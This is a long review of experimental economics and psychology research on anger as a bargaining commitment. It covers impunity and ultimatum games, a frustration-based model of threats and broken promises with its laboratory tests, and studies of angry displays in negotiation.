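Calculated deterrence can't explain the private rejections. The proposer loses nothing and never learns of the rejection, so he has no reason to behave differently next time. A dislike of inequality would favour taking the 200 yen, and a desire for retribution gives the responder no reason to refuse it. Private rejection makes more sense if she is disposed to refuse insulting offers without checking whether refusing achieves anything.

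Yamagishi and colleagues interpret the result as support for the idea that emotion is a commitment device. In their view, anger makes people disregard the immediate consequences, which over time earns them a reputation for reliability. This crude disposition may be more binding than a careful one, because a responder who considers whether rejecting will benefit her will see that it won't in an ordinary one-off game either.

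Yet the rejection rate fell by about half when the proposer could keep his money. Many of the rejections in the ordinary game therefore depended on the proposer losing money. At most, the experiment shows that some people have the crude disposition and others retaliate only when it hurts the proposer.

### Was it really private?

*Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2012) objected that Yamagishi's responders were not fully anonymous. In some of the studies, an experimenter collected each responder's envelope and later returned it, and in another, a computer recorded the choices. A responder might have rejected 200 yen to avoid looking weak to the experimenter.

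Their own experiment involved 427 students at a university in Hefei, China. Each student picked an envelope containing an offer, supposedly from an earlier participant, and the cash that went with it. The student took the envelope into a cubicle, removed the money or left it inside, sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. Some did this alone and others with an experimenter watching. In every case the supposed proposer kept his share. These are the rejection rates for an offer of 2 yuan out of 10:

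| | Proposer would learn of the rejection | Proposer would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watching | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Nobody watching | 52.6% | 31.3% |

Rejections fell sharply when nobody could know about them, so the students did care how they looked. But nearly a third still left the money in the envelope. Ma and colleagues conclude that negative emotions can drive rejection without any concern for reputation.

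Two yuan was worth only about 30 US cents, so this is a weak test of whether people will bear a real loss. The students also said, without pay, whether they would accept or reject each split from 9:1 to 1:9. In the fully private condition, 36 percent said they would reject 2 yuan out of 10, but 24 percent said they would reject 8. People are unlikely to be angry about getting most of the money. Some of these students may have objected to unequal splits in either direction, and others may have answered carelessly, so anger probably explains only part of the private rejection.

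### Experiments that found almost no such rejection

Other experiments have found very little rejection in impunity games. *Self regulation in ultimatum bargaining* (Kirk, 2011) describes one in which responders accepted 30 percent of unfair offers in the ordinary game, 46 percent when they were anonymous, and nearly 100 percent when rejecting couldn't reduce the proposer's share.

Buskens and colleagues' experiment is the most careful. In it, 156 students in Utrecht played 48 short games, half ultimatum games and half impunity games, with a new random partner each time. The proposer could offer either half or 20 percent, and only the responder knew which game they were playing. Responders therefore had no reason to expect worse offers in one game than in the other. They rejected 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 percent in the impunity game.

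Responders also reported feeling angrier about unfair offers in the impunity game, where they hardly ever rejected them. Electrodes on some responders' faces detected slightly more frowning after unfair offers, but frowning did not predict rejection. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people reject because they prefer to punish unfair behaviour or to restore equality, and that anger does not override their judgement of the consequences.

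Yamagishi had argued that earlier impunity experiments found few rejections because the instructions did not use the words "accept" and "reject". Buskens and colleagues did use them, so wording can't explain their result. Repetition might explain it, since each responder received about 20 unfair offers, and a gesture someone is willing to make once may seem pointless the tenth time. Responders also played both games, which made it obvious that rejection in the impunity game had no effect on the proposer.

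These results are strong evidence against a temper that ignores consequences altogether, but they weaken Frank's argument less than Buskens and colleagues suppose. The motive they think most likely, a preference for retaliating, is the same as a retribution term. Frank's argument requires only that Jones would rather lose a day's pay than let Smith get away with the briefcase, not that he would make sacrifices that leave Smith unharmed.

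The experiment resembles the proposed test in which a responder can hurt the proposer without his knowing she did it. Proposers saw only their total earnings after all 48 games and never learned who had rejected which offers. Responders still rejected a third of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game. The secrecy was incomplete, because a proposer with a low total could guess that somebody had rejected his offers. But the result fits a taste for retribution better than an attempt to get better treatment from a particular person.

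It is harder to say whether that taste is anger. Responders rated their anger after all the games were over, and those in the impunity game may have been angrier because they couldn't punish anyone. Buskens and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, which linked rejection to people's social preferences and to aggression. They also mention a more recent study in which rejection was more closely related to disappointment than to anger.

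### Self-respect and habit

A responder might also refuse a low offer because taking it feels degrading, and Yamagishi came to favour a similar explanation. In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, Yamagishi and colleagues (2012) found that people who rejected unfair offers were no more likely than others to cooperate or return a kindness in other games. They concluded that responders reject to avoid an inferior status. Buskens and colleagues did find some connection with concern for others. Responders who placed more weight on other people's payoffs rejected 46 percent of unfair ultimatum offers, while the rest rejected 27 percent.

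In *Rejecting unfairness*, Civai (2013) suggests an even less emotional explanation, in which people treat an equal split as the default and reject any other split unless they have a reason to accept it.

In the ordinary ultimatum game, rejecting an offer also punishes the proposer, so even a very high rejection rate is not firm evidence that people will go out of their way to take revenge. A responder may refuse from anger, pride or habit, and although the proposer need not care which, the motive matters in other settings. Self-respect, for example, could make someone turn down an insulting settlement, but it gives him less reason to lose a day's pay by taking a thief to court when nobody has offered him anything.

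### Ten minutes to cool down

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) tested how long the urge to reject lasts. In Maastricht, 168 students played for 10 euros. Every responder saw her offer immediately. Half decided right away and then filled in a questionnaire. The other half filled in the questionnaire first, which delayed their decision by about ten minutes.

| Offer | Accepted at once | Accepted after about ten minutes |
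|---|---|---|
| €1 | 0% | 66% |
| €2 | 16% | 75% |

For higher offers, the delay made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether the questionnaire covered favourite colours, puzzles like those in an intelligence test or opinions on social justice. Each percentage comes from few offers, because each condition had only 42 responders and most offers were higher than this.

The delay made low offers much more profitable for proposers. Without a delay, an offer of €1 earned the proposer nothing and an offer of €2 earned about €1.30 on average, so proposers did best by offering half. When the responder had to wait, either low offer earned the proposer about €6. Proposers knew beforehand whether there would be a delay, and those who expected one offered somewhat less.

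A longer wait does not always have this effect. In *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, Schmitz, Roider and Oechssler tested a 24-hour cooling-off period in a large internet experiment. The wait reduced rejections when players were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes, but rejections were more common when they were dividing cash, and remained so after the wait. A day is much longer than ten minutes, so the cash result is hard to reconcile with the idea that anger simply fades with time. Perhaps people who have already settled on an answer tend to stand by it, or perhaps the questionnaires in Maastricht distracted responders more than a day at home would.

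Even if anger fades in minutes, it can still commit someone who can act at once and irreversibly. A responder who rejects in the first minute destroys the proposer's money for good. Someone who throws a punch, or who storms out and sells the house to another buyer, can't undo it either. But the commitment fails against an opponent who controls the timing. He can make his offer on a Friday afternoon, which is when public administrations often release bad news, as Grimm and Mengel note, and the other side can't reply until Monday.

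Smith has the same advantage, because Jones can't prosecute him in ten minutes. Jones's anger would have to return whenever he thought about the theft, or drive him to do something irrevocable on the first day, such as telling everyone he knows that he will take Smith to court. Neither delay experiment tested this, because the researchers gave responders time to cool down but didn't remind them of the offence.

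## Threats and frustration: a model and its laboratory test

People tend to get angriest about losing something they were counting on. A responder who expected $2 out of $10 may take it calmly, while one who expected $5 may reject the same $2. The vengeance models leave this out because they treat temper as a fixed taste. *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith, 2019) makes anger depend on expectations instead. In such a model, a person may become more willing to take revenge just by telling someone that she will.

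### How the model measures frustration

Frustration here means the shortfall between the payoff a player expected and the best one she can still get. If she can still get what she expected, it is zero. When her turn comes, she chooses the action with the highest value of

own payoff − *θ* × frustration × other player's payoff.

*θ* (theta) measures how readily she turns frustration into hostility. If *θ* is 0.05 and the best she can get is $10 less than she expected, she puts a weight of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on the other player's losses, so she will give up $1 to make him lose more than $2. This is a retribution term, but it is zero when she has not been disappointed.

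A player's frustration depends on the best payoff she can still get, not on the one she will actually get. Otherwise, a player who planned to throw away a good outcome could become angry about losing it and carry out the plan for that reason. The player who moves first tries only to earn as much as possible, because nothing has happened yet to frustrate him.

### The deterrence game

*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) applies the model to a small bargaining game. A proposer can share, which gives him $7 and the responder $13, or he can grab. If he grabs, the responder can accept, which gives him $17 and her $3, or punish him, which leaves both with nothing.

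If she expected him to share and he grabs, the most she can get falls from $13 to $3, so her frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − *θ* × 10 × 17 = 3 − 170*θ* to her, and punishing is worth 0, so she punishes if *θ* is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If she expected him to grab and planned to accept, she expected $3 and can still get it, so her frustration is zero and she takes the $3 however large *θ* is.

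The game therefore has two equilibria when *θ* is above 0.018. In one, he shares because he knows that a grab would make her angry enough to punish him. In the other, he grabs, and she accepts because she expected it. A bad temper can deter bad treatment, but it does not protect people who have learned to expect it.

In another equilibrium, both players act unpredictably. She punishes 10 out of 17 grabs, which makes sharing and grabbing equally profitable for him. He grabs just often enough to keep her undecided about punishing him, which is 55 percent of the time if *θ* is 0.05 and 70 percent if it is 0.1. The angrier responder faces more grabs because she is undecided only if she expected less. Battigalli and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar game.

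### How stating a threat can make it credible

Suppose *θ* is 0.05, and the responder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the proposer will share. If she plans to accept a grab, she expects 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 3 = $5. A grab frustrates her by 2, so accepting is worth 3 − 0.05 × 2 × 17 = 1.3 to her, and she accepts.

Now she sends him a message saying that she will punish a grab. Punishing would leave her with nothing, so if she thinks the message raises the chance of sharing to 80 percent, she expects 0.8 × 13 = $10.40. A grab would then frustrate her by 10.4 − 3 = 7.4, and accepting it would be worth 3 − 0.05 × 7.4 × 17, or about −3.3. She would rather punish him, so she would now carry out her threat. This gives the proposer a reason to believe it, which justifies her higher expectations.

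In standard game theory her message would change nothing, because the payoffs stay the same. Here, sending the message changes her incentives. In Schelling's terms, it would be only a warning if anger had already changed them before she spoke.

The argument is circular, though, since the threat changes her incentives only if she expects him to believe it. If both players regard threats as empty, he grabs, she isn't surprised, and she accepts. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which she threatens and he shares, but the empty-threat outcome is also an equilibrium, so the theory shows that threats can work without predicting that they will.

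How quickly she adjusts her expectations also matters. *Threats and Anger* (Battigalli, 2025), a set of lecture slides, includes a version of the model that compares her payoff with what she expected at the start of the current period. If she has to wait until the next period to retaliate, she has already adjusted her expectations to the bad news and is no longer frustrated. This could explain why responders in Maastricht accepted more low offers after a ten-minute wait.

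### Accidents, intentions and bystanders

Battigalli and colleagues consider three ways a frustrated person might direct her anger. In their example, a handyman hits his thumb with a hammer while his apprentice stands nearby. With "simple anger", he may take his anger out on the apprentice. If he blames only people whose behaviour caused his frustration, he leaves the apprentice alone. In the strictest version, he blames only people who meant to frustrate him.

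There is some evidence for simple anger outside the laboratory. Battigalli and colleagues cite a 2011 study by David Card and Gordon Dahl, who found that reports of domestic violence rose after local football teams unexpectedly lost. But anger like this doesn't give anyone a reason to behave better, because it is directed at people who did nothing wrong.

The version based on intentions creates a different problem for deterrence. In the equilibrium where the proposer shares, the responder is certain that he means to share. The usual definition of equilibrium requires her to go on believing this even if he grabs, so she has to treat the grab as a slip. She doesn't blame him and accepts the $3, so he can grab safely. This is mostly a fault of the definition, since someone who takes $17 after reading a threat has probably not slipped. Battigalli and colleagues call the definition questionable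 too. But the problem can also arise in practice. A victim who forgives accidents avoids some revenge that would hurt her too, as in the vengeance model, but gives others a reason to pass off their grabs as accidents.

Battigalli and colleagues also prove that in two-player games like this one, an anger-prone responder's average material payoff in equilibrium is never lower than a calm one's. They see this as support for Sell, Tooby and Cosmides's view that anger evolved as a bargaining tool. The support is limited, because the proof assumes that the proposer knows how irritable the responder is and that nobody makes mistakes. In Friedman and Singh's model, the losses from having a temper came from accidents. Anger can also harm third parties. In one example, a leader gives up an option that would anger one follower. That follower then gets 2 instead of 1, while a bystander gets 2 instead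 of 3.

### The experiment

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the model on 294 people at Virginia Tech. Each participant kept the same role for 20 rounds and met a randomly chosen stranger in each. In half of the sessions, responders could send proposers a short message. In half of the rounds, the proposer had to grab twice before the responder could punish him, and any message came after his first grab.

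The responder's payoff from accepting a grab also varied, from $1 to $5, but a grab always moved $10 from her to the proposer. Participants received a flat $5 for reporting what they expected and what they planned to do, because paying for accuracy could have encouraged them to act as they had predicted.

Overall, proposers shared in 58.2 percent of rounds with messages and 40.8 percent without. Responders punished 30.3 percent of grabs in both conditions. These are the results for the rounds in which a single grab was enough:

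| Responder's payoff from accepting | *θ* needed to punish an unexpected grab | Shared, without messages | Shared, with messages | Grabs punished, without messages | Grabs punished, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.005 | 68% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| $2 | 0.011 | 65% | 75% | 48% | 50% |
| $3 | 0.018 | 35% | 63% | 38% | 31% |
| $4 | 0.025 | 14% | 35% | 23% | 24% |
| $5 | 0.033 | 8% | 25% | 8% | 20% |

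When responders had more to lose by punishing, they punished less often and proposers shared less often. The model predicts this, but so does any theory in which people take revenge less often when it costs them more.

Based on the outcome rates, messages raised responders' average earnings from $6.57 to $8.39 per round and lowered proposers' from $9.85 to $9.08. Of the responders' $1.82 gain, $0.77 came from proposers. The other $1.05 was a net gain for the pair, because punishment, which destroys the whole $20, ended about 13 percent of rounds instead of 18 percent.

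### Threats and other messages

About 54 percent of the messages were threats to punish a grab. The figures below leave out rounds that ended before the responder could send a message.

| | After a threat | After another message |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer shared, single-grab rounds | 66% (264 of 401) | 46% (162 of 349) |
| Proposer shared, two-grab rounds | 55% (169 of 308) | 34% (85 of 249) |
| Responder punished a grab, single-grab rounds | 43% (59 of 137) | 18% (33 of 187) |
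| Responder punished a grab, two-grab rounds | 43% (60 of 139) | 23% (38 of 164) |

Responders were about twice as likely to punish a grab if they had threatened to, but they did not carry out most of the threats that proposers ignored. At a punishment rate of 43 percent, a proposer who grabbed in the $3 version would average about $9.70, compared with $7 from sharing. Sharing pays more in that version only if the chance of punishment exceeds 10/17, or about 59 percent.

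Proposers seem to have overestimated the risk of punishment, mainly when messages were allowed. In single-grab rounds without messages, they put the chance of punishment at 41 percent on average, close to the 38 percent that responders planned. With messages, proposers' estimate rose to 60 percent, but responders' plans rose only to 45 percent. In the model's equilibria, proposers' estimates match responders' plans.

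Threats also raised responders' own expectations, as the theory requires. In single-grab rounds, responders put the chance of sharing at 31 percent without messages and 45 percent with them, and those who sent threats were more optimistic than those who sent something else. Messages other than threats had little effect on proposers' expectations in these rounds. In two-grab rounds, proposers became less worried about punishment when the message wasn't a threat, perhaps because they had been expecting one.

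After the experiment, responders rated their anger about a single grab at 4.6 out of 10 on average. Those who reported more anger had punished more often. Responders who had mostly sent threats reported slightly more anger than the rest, but the difference was barely significant in single-grab rounds and not significant in two-grab rounds.

### Did threatening make people more willing to punish?

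The researchers decided which sessions would have messages, so the increase in sharing is good evidence that messages affected proposers. But responders chose whether to send threats. Those who said they were more willing to punish unfair treatment also sent more threats, so they might have punished more grabs even if they hadn't sent any.

The punishment rates fit this explanation well. Without messages, responders punished 30 percent of grabs. With messages, they punished 43 percent after a threat and 20 percent after anything else, so the overall rate was again 30 percent. Messages could have produced these figures by revealing who was already willing to punish, without changing anyone's willingness. Many of the threats would then be what Schelling called warnings. They would still help responders, but not because frustration had made them credible.

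The best evidence against this explanation comes from responders' plans, which cover every round, including those in which the proposer shared and the responder never had to decide. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019), an earlier draft with the same data, found that messages raised planned punishment by about 6 percentage points. Plans predicted behaviour well, but they were only statements of intent, and someone who has just sent a threat has an obvious reason to report a matching plan.

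Expectations also explain less of the link between threats and punishment than the theory suggests. The odds that a responder would punish a grab were about 3.4 times as high if she had threatened to. They were still 2.8 times as high when the 2025 analysis controlled for how likely she had thought sharing was, so most of the link remains unexplained. Her expectation did predict punishment separately, which supports the model, because someone who cared only about the final amounts would ignore it. Part of the remaining link may arise because a responder threatens in the rounds when she is already determined to punish, which the analysis's controls for individual responders would not capture.

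A responder might also carry out a threat because she dislikes going back on her word. In 2004, Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson used a preference for consistency and a dislike of inequality to explain a similar experiment. They had very little evidence about threats, however, because participants made only five that they could have carried out, and carried out one. Dufwenberg and colleagues also describe a 2003 ultimatum experiment by Rachel Croson and others, in which responders who threatened to reject low offers received better offers and were more likely to reject low ones. Here too, responders chose whether to threaten, so the threats themselves may not explain the higher rejection rate.

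A cleaner test would withhold some threats at random and tell their senders before the proposer moves. If frustration makes threats credible, a responder who knows the proposer never saw her threat should expect less from him and punish less often. If she is simply inclined to punish, withholding the threat should make no difference. A wish to keep her word might also weaken if nobody received the threat, so the test would distinguish frustration from temperament better than from that wish.

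*Credible Threats* is a February 2025 working paper that still contains notes between its writers, and no later version appears to be public. Its main outcome figures match those in the 2019 draft, so the newer version adds theory but not a second test.

### Broken promises

*Promises and Punishment* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), a companion study, applies the model to promises. An investor and her partner start with $5 each. She can keep her money, or invest it and double the total to $20. If she invests, he can share or take. If he takes, she can accept the smaller amount he leaves her or reject it, in which case both get nothing.

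In one version, sharing gives her $13 and him $7, while taking leaves her $3 and gives him $17. An investor who expected him to share is frustrated by 10 if he takes, and rejects if *θ* is above 0.018, as in the deterrence game. Even an investor who expected only the $5 she could have kept is frustrated by 2 when left with $3, and rejects if *θ* is above 3/34, or about 0.088. Above that higher threshold, she would punish him for taking whichever outcome she had expected, so he shares, and she can safely invest. In the deterrence game, no value of *θ* is high enough to rule out the bad equilibrium, because a responder who expects a grab had no safe $5 to keep and so is not frustrated by it.

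If *θ* is between 0.018 and 0.088, the players may either invest and share or not invest at all. A promise to share can then help by raising the investor's hopes. If her partner breaks the promise, she will be more frustrated and more likely to reject, which gives him a reason to keep it.

An earlier version, *Promises and Punishment* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2021), gives results from 200 participants. Pairs invested and shared in 60.1 percent of rounds with messages and 46.7 percent of rounds without. Every participant played ten rounds of each kind, and groups that began with messages kept cooperating in the later rounds without them. The first ten rounds therefore give a cleaner comparison, with rates of 58.9 percent with messages and 35.2 percent without.

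When investors invested after receiving a promise, partners kept it in 283 of 298 cases. Investors rejected after 10 of the 15 broken promises, compared with 72 of the 189 times that a partner took the money without having made a promise. The model predicts this difference, but 15 cases are too few to provide strong evidence. The difference has a one-tailed *p* value of 0.03 when each decision is counted separately, but is not significant at the usual threshold when the comparison is between people.

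Investors' expectations also predicted rejection. Those who thought sharing 10 percentage points more likely were about 2.5 points more likely to reject if the partner took the money. In their stated plans, investors also rejected more often when the partner took $10 from them than when he took $4, after controlling for how much they would give up by rejecting. Frustration depends on how much an investor would have received if her partner had shared, which gives someone who only dislikes unequal shares no reason to reject.

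Dufwenberg and colleagues also argue that a dislike of inequality cannot explain the behaviour of 36 of the 100 investors. These investors rejected one amount but accepted a smaller one, or accepted an amount in one round and rejected it in another. Changing expectations could explain this, but so could indecision or learning over the 20 rounds.

### Other tests of the model

Experiments that manipulated people's expectations provide stronger evidence that expectations matter. Battigalli cites ultimatum game studies by Alan Sanfey (2009) and by Ting Xiang and colleagues (2013), in which rejections varied with the offers responders had been led to expect. These studies avoid the problem of people choosing their own messages, but they do not test whether a threat can raise its sender's expectations.

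Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020) tested another prediction of the model. If responders have to say in advance how they would react to each offer, nothing has frustrated them yet, so high expectations shouldn't make them more willing to punish. According to the 2019 draft of the threats study, responders with high expectations punished more when they replied to an actual offer, but not when they decided in advance.

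Battigalli reports that the model fitted the men in that experiment better, while a dislike of unfairness explained the women's behaviour better. The promises study found a similar pattern, in which expecting the partner to share predicted planned rejection among men but not clearly among women. But the researchers had not planned to compare men and women, and the gap between the two estimates is small enough to be due to chance.

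The evidence is less favourable to simple anger. Emil Persson (2018) studied people who lost money unexpectedly through bad luck. According to the 2019 draft, they reacted emotionally but did not change their behaviour, which fits the versions of the model in which anger depends on blaming someone.

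## Experiments on displays of anger in bargaining

The responders in the threat experiments could only write to the proposers, but many people who bargain can also see or hear each other. Visible anger should help a threat if it convinces the other side that the threatener would rather lose money than back down. But the other side may ignore the anger or get angry too.

### An angry face behind a demand

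Lawrence Ian Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker (2014) tested this in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*. They ran an online ultimatum game over one dollar, in which the responder made a demand before the proposer made an offer. The proposer read the demand and watched a short video, supposedly of the responder but actually of an actress trained to look either angry or neutral. The demand was either for half the money or for at least 70 percent.

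Proposers who read a responder's demand for 70 percent offered more on average if her face was angry. When she demanded half, her expression did not affect their offers.

If a responder demands 70 cents of a dollar and threatens to reject anything less, a proposer who gives in keeps 30 cents. If he offers an equal split instead, he keeps 50 cents unless she rejects it, so giving in is better only if he thinks the chance of rejection is above 40 percent. Responders rarely reject equal splits, so her words alone give him little reason to believe her. A demand for half needs less support to be believable because, as Reed and DeScioli point out, responders often reject smaller offers even without having threatened to.

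This difference between the two demands is better evidence for the commitment argument than a general effect of anger would be. If angry faces frightened proposers, or made them want to placate the responder, offers should have risen for both demands. Offers rose only when the threat was hard to believe, which suggests that the angry faces made it more credible. Proposers also knew that the responder would get nothing by rejecting, so her anger could not mean that she had a better deal elsewhere. In the same year, Sell and colleagues argued that an angry face makes a person look physically stronger, but a responder could not use physical strength against a stranger on the internet.

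Another possible explanation is that most proposers were already offering half. A proposer has no reason to offer more than the responder demands, so in that case even a frightening face could not have raised offers much.

Reed and DeScioli addressed a similar problem in an experiment on sadness. Each participant had 90 fish, worth a cent each, and could send up to 30 to a partner who claimed to have lost everything in a storm. Participants sent about 17 on average when the partner looked sad and 11 when her face was neutral. When the experimenter confirmed the loss, a sad face no longer made people more generous, so the expression had apparently worked by making the claim believable. The equivalent test for anger would be to bind the responder to her threat, tell the proposer that she is bound, and see whether her angry face still affects his offer.

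### Whether the face tells the truth

Reed, DeScioli and Pinker conclude that angry expressions are honest signals. Their experiment shows that proposers treat an angry face as evidence, but it can't show that the evidence is reliable, because an actress posed the expressions. If anything, her success shows that a trained person can fake anger convincingly.

*Predictably angry-facial cues provide a credible signal of destructive behavior* (2018) tested whether people can tell from responders' faces who will reject a low offer. Observers trying to identify the responders who had rejected one did 10 percent better than chance, which means they were right about 55 percent of the time if guessing is right half the time. Responders in the study who were angry about a low offer were also more likely to reject it.

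A stranger's face therefore reveals something about her temper, but it seems to reveal much less than one of Friedman and Singh's numerical examples assumes. In that example, partners misjudged 10 percent of trusters, whereas observers who are right 55 percent of the time misjudge 45 percent. People who have seen how someone behaves when cheated can presumably judge her more accurately.

### An angry buyer of mobile phones

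Most research on anger in negotiation has expressed the anger in words instead of facial expressions. The best-known study is *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), by Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead. *Emotion in social conflict* (Van Kleef, 2004) describes the first experiment in detail. The participants were 128 students in Amsterdam, who each tried to sell a consignment of mobile phones, bargaining over the price, warranty and service contract. The best possible deal was worth 760 points, and points earned tickets in a lottery for about $40.

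The buyer was a computer program that the students took for another student, and it made everyone the same series of offers. After three of the six rounds, the seller read a note about what the buyer intended to offer next. In one version the note included an angry remark, such as "this offer makes me really angry", in another it included a happy remark, and in a third it included neither. Sellers believed that the buyer didn't know they could read these notes, so they had no reason to suspect a bluff.

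| Buyer's remarks | Seller's average demand (points) | Points conceded between rounds 1 and 6 | Seller's impression of the buyer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 490 | 210 | 1.68 |
| None | 540 | 173 | 2.75 |
| Happy | 553 | 122 | 3.55 |

Sellers conceded about a fifth more to an angry buyer than to one who showed no emotion. The difference in concessions between angry and happy buyers was much larger, but more than half of it arose because sellers conceded less to a happy buyer than to an unemotional one. Sellers conceded more to an angry buyer even though they became angrier themselves and formed a poor opinion of him.

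The second experiment showed that this happened because sellers used the buyer's emotion to estimate the worst terms he would accept, and adjusted their demands accordingly. If he was angry, they inferred that he was already close to his limit.

But having a limit is different from being committed. A buyer who can resell a phone for only $120 will refuse to pay $130 even when he is calm, and his anger may only reveal that limit. The anger Frank describes would make a buyer walk away from a deal that would have earned him money. Sellers in Amsterdam did not know the buyer's payoffs, so they could not tell which kind of anger they faced. Reed, DeScioli and Pinker's result is closer to Frank's argument because their proposers knew that the responder would lose money by rejecting any offer.

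### When the other side can walk away

Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, argued that showing anger wins concessions only from people with poor alternatives to a deal. In their first experiment, participants read a scenario about a negotiator who was either angry or not. In the second, pairs negotiated face to face after the researchers had advised one member of each pair to show either anger or no emotion. In both experiments, people with poor alternatives conceded more to an angry negotiator. The second also gave evidence that they conceded because they thought the angry person was tougher.

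Suppose a seller can settle for $50 or hold out for $80 and risk the buyer leaving. If she has no other buyer, holding out earns more on average when the chance that he leaves is below 37.5 percent. If someone else will pay her $45, holding out earns more when that chance is below about 86 percent. A furious buyer who raises her estimate of that chance from 20 to 60 percent will get her to settle in the first case but not in the second.

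So people concede most to an angry counterpart when losing the deal would hurt them most. This fits the commitment argument, but also any other explanation in which people concede because they fear the talks will fail.

Anger can also make the other side less generous. ScienceBlog describes an experiment in which Asian and Asian American participants conceded less to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one. In another experiment, they conceded more to an angry opponent if the researchers told them expressing anger was acceptable. European Americans became less willing to concede when told that expressing anger was unacceptable. The difference between the groups therefore seems to depend on whether people think anger is appropriate, since those who think it isn't may want to punish it.

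The same explanation may cover two other findings. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) found that anger about an offer won larger concessions than anger at the person who made it. Harinck and Van Kleef (2012) found that anger provoked retaliation when the dispute was about values instead of interests. People can accept that their offer was too low more easily than that they are bad people or that their principles are wrong.

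The effect of anger also depends on the setting and on how strong the anger is. *Good Anger*, a blog post on negotiation, reports two experiments in which anger won concessions only when the situation balanced cooperation and competition. It seemed out of place when people were mainly cooperating, and inflamed tempers when they were mainly competing. According to Rice Business' *When Is Anger Persuasive, And When Is It Just Off-Putting?*, the management researchers Hajo Adam and Jeanne Brett also found that some anger works better than none but too much causes problems. In the models, a temper beyond the level needed for deterrence is wasteful because revenge uses up more resources, but in these experiments, excessive anger can put the other side off before anyone takes revenge.

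### Anger that looks put on

People who fake anger sometimes succeed, although Frank argued that anger has to be hard to fake. In Sinaceur and Tiedens's second experiment, negotiators showed anger on the researchers' advice and still won concessions from people with poor alternatives. strategy+business' *Get More by Getting Mad* summarises a 2009 study by Eduardo Andrade and Teck-Hua Ho as finding that real or faked anger usually helps, though it can backfire if someone presses it too aggressively.

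Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and van Kleef reported in 2013 that negotiators who saw someone fake anger trusted him less and demanded more than if he had shown no emotion. Anger that looked genuine lowered their demands.

This makes faking anger less attractive than it was in the ten-dollar game, where a calm responder lost nothing if her scowl failed to convince. If an unconvincing scowl makes the other side demand more, she can end up worse off than if she had shown no anger.

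People also seem to resent faked anger more than hidden anger. Ye, Lelieveld and colleagues (2023) let participants decide whether to give a bonus to opponents who had lied about their emotions. Some opponents were angry but claimed to be happy. Others were happy but claimed to be angry, the only one of the two lies that could have won them a better deal. Participants gave the bonus less often to those who had faked anger.

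### Anger when cash is at stake

*The Effects of Emotional Expressions in Negotiation* (Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 64 published and unpublished studies, supports the general result that anger wins concessions. Negotiators who expressed negative emotions generally won larger concessions, though the other side trusted them less. Power, culture and study design all affected the results. People conceded partly because they inferred that the angry person was tough or near his limit, and partly because of how his anger made them feel.

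However, a meta-analysis can't correct for a weakness that most of its studies share. Adam and Brett reviewed 142 studies of anger in negotiation in 2015. Jang and Bottom report in *Tactical Anger in Negotiation* that 85 percent of these studies used a computer program or an accomplice of the researchers as one of the negotiators, and that only 6 percent paid participants directly according to the deal they made. The students in Amsterdam, for example, risked only a slightly smaller chance of winning $40. A person with so little to lose may concede just to stop the unpleasant messages.

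Jang and Bottom therefore ran an experiment in which real buyers and sellers bargained in pairs over a software package for cash. Every 1,000 points was worth a dollar, and each person could earn up to $11.50. The researchers told some buyers to express anger and others to stay neutral, and offered them up to $2.50 extra if the seller found the emotion convincing. Excluding pairs who could not finish the task left 66 pairs.

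Buyers whom the researchers had told to be angry did no better than neutral ones, and buyers who seemed angrier to the seller or to independent readers did no better either. With only 66 pairs, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But Jang and Bottom also cite two papers by Rachel Campagna and colleagues, from 2016 and 2019, as finding no tangible benefit from anger in two-person negotiations with real money at stake. The safest conclusion is that anger often wins concessions when conceding costs little, and that its effect on larger sums is uncertain.

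That is a problem for Frank's argument, because a temper that wins only trivial concessions would not make up for the losses from acting on it. Reed, DeScioli and Pinker's experiment does not settle the matter, because although they paid proposers real money, only one dollar was at stake.

Many of Jang and Bottom's buyers were also reluctant to act angry. Of the 37 buyers told to express anger whose pairs reached the bonus stage with usable ratings, 11 earned no bonus, compared with 3 of 28 neutral buyers. In another of their studies, 125 students chose between imaginary negotiations with different payoffs and messages. Jang and Bottom calculated from their choices that the students disliked sending an angry message as much as losing about 26,800 points, although the most anyone could earn was 15,000. They disliked receiving one as much as losing about 11,500.

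The choices were hypothetical, so the exact figures don't mean much. But if most people dislike faking anger this much, people who fake it may be rarer than the models predict, even where a convincing display would get them a better deal. Other people's dislike of faking would not stop a practised bully, who has the most to gain when few others are bluffing.

### After the agreement

Most experiments stop once the negotiators reach a deal, but in practice someone then has to do the work or deliver the goods. Someone who conceded to an angry counterpart may take revenge at that stage, when the counterpart can't easily detect it. Jang and Bottom cite a 2012 study by Wang, Northcraft and van Kleef in which angry messages increased retaliation. *Good Anger* also warns that anger can lead to sabotage even when the other side believes it is genuine.

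In the second part of Jang and Bottom's cash experiment, after the deal, each seller secretly chose how many points to spend on the project. The minimum, 5,000, gave it a 50 percent chance of success, and the maximum, 8,500, gave it an 80 percent chance. Success was worth 20,000 points more to the buyer than failure. Sellers who thought the buyer had been angrier also thought he was less benevolent, and sellers who thought he was less benevolent spent less.

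By this route, each extra point of anger on a scale from 0 to 8 was associated with about 56 fewer points of effort. Moving from no anger to the maximum would reduce effort by about 450 points and the chance of success by about 4 percentage points. The loss is modest, but the buyer had gained nothing from his anger to offset it.

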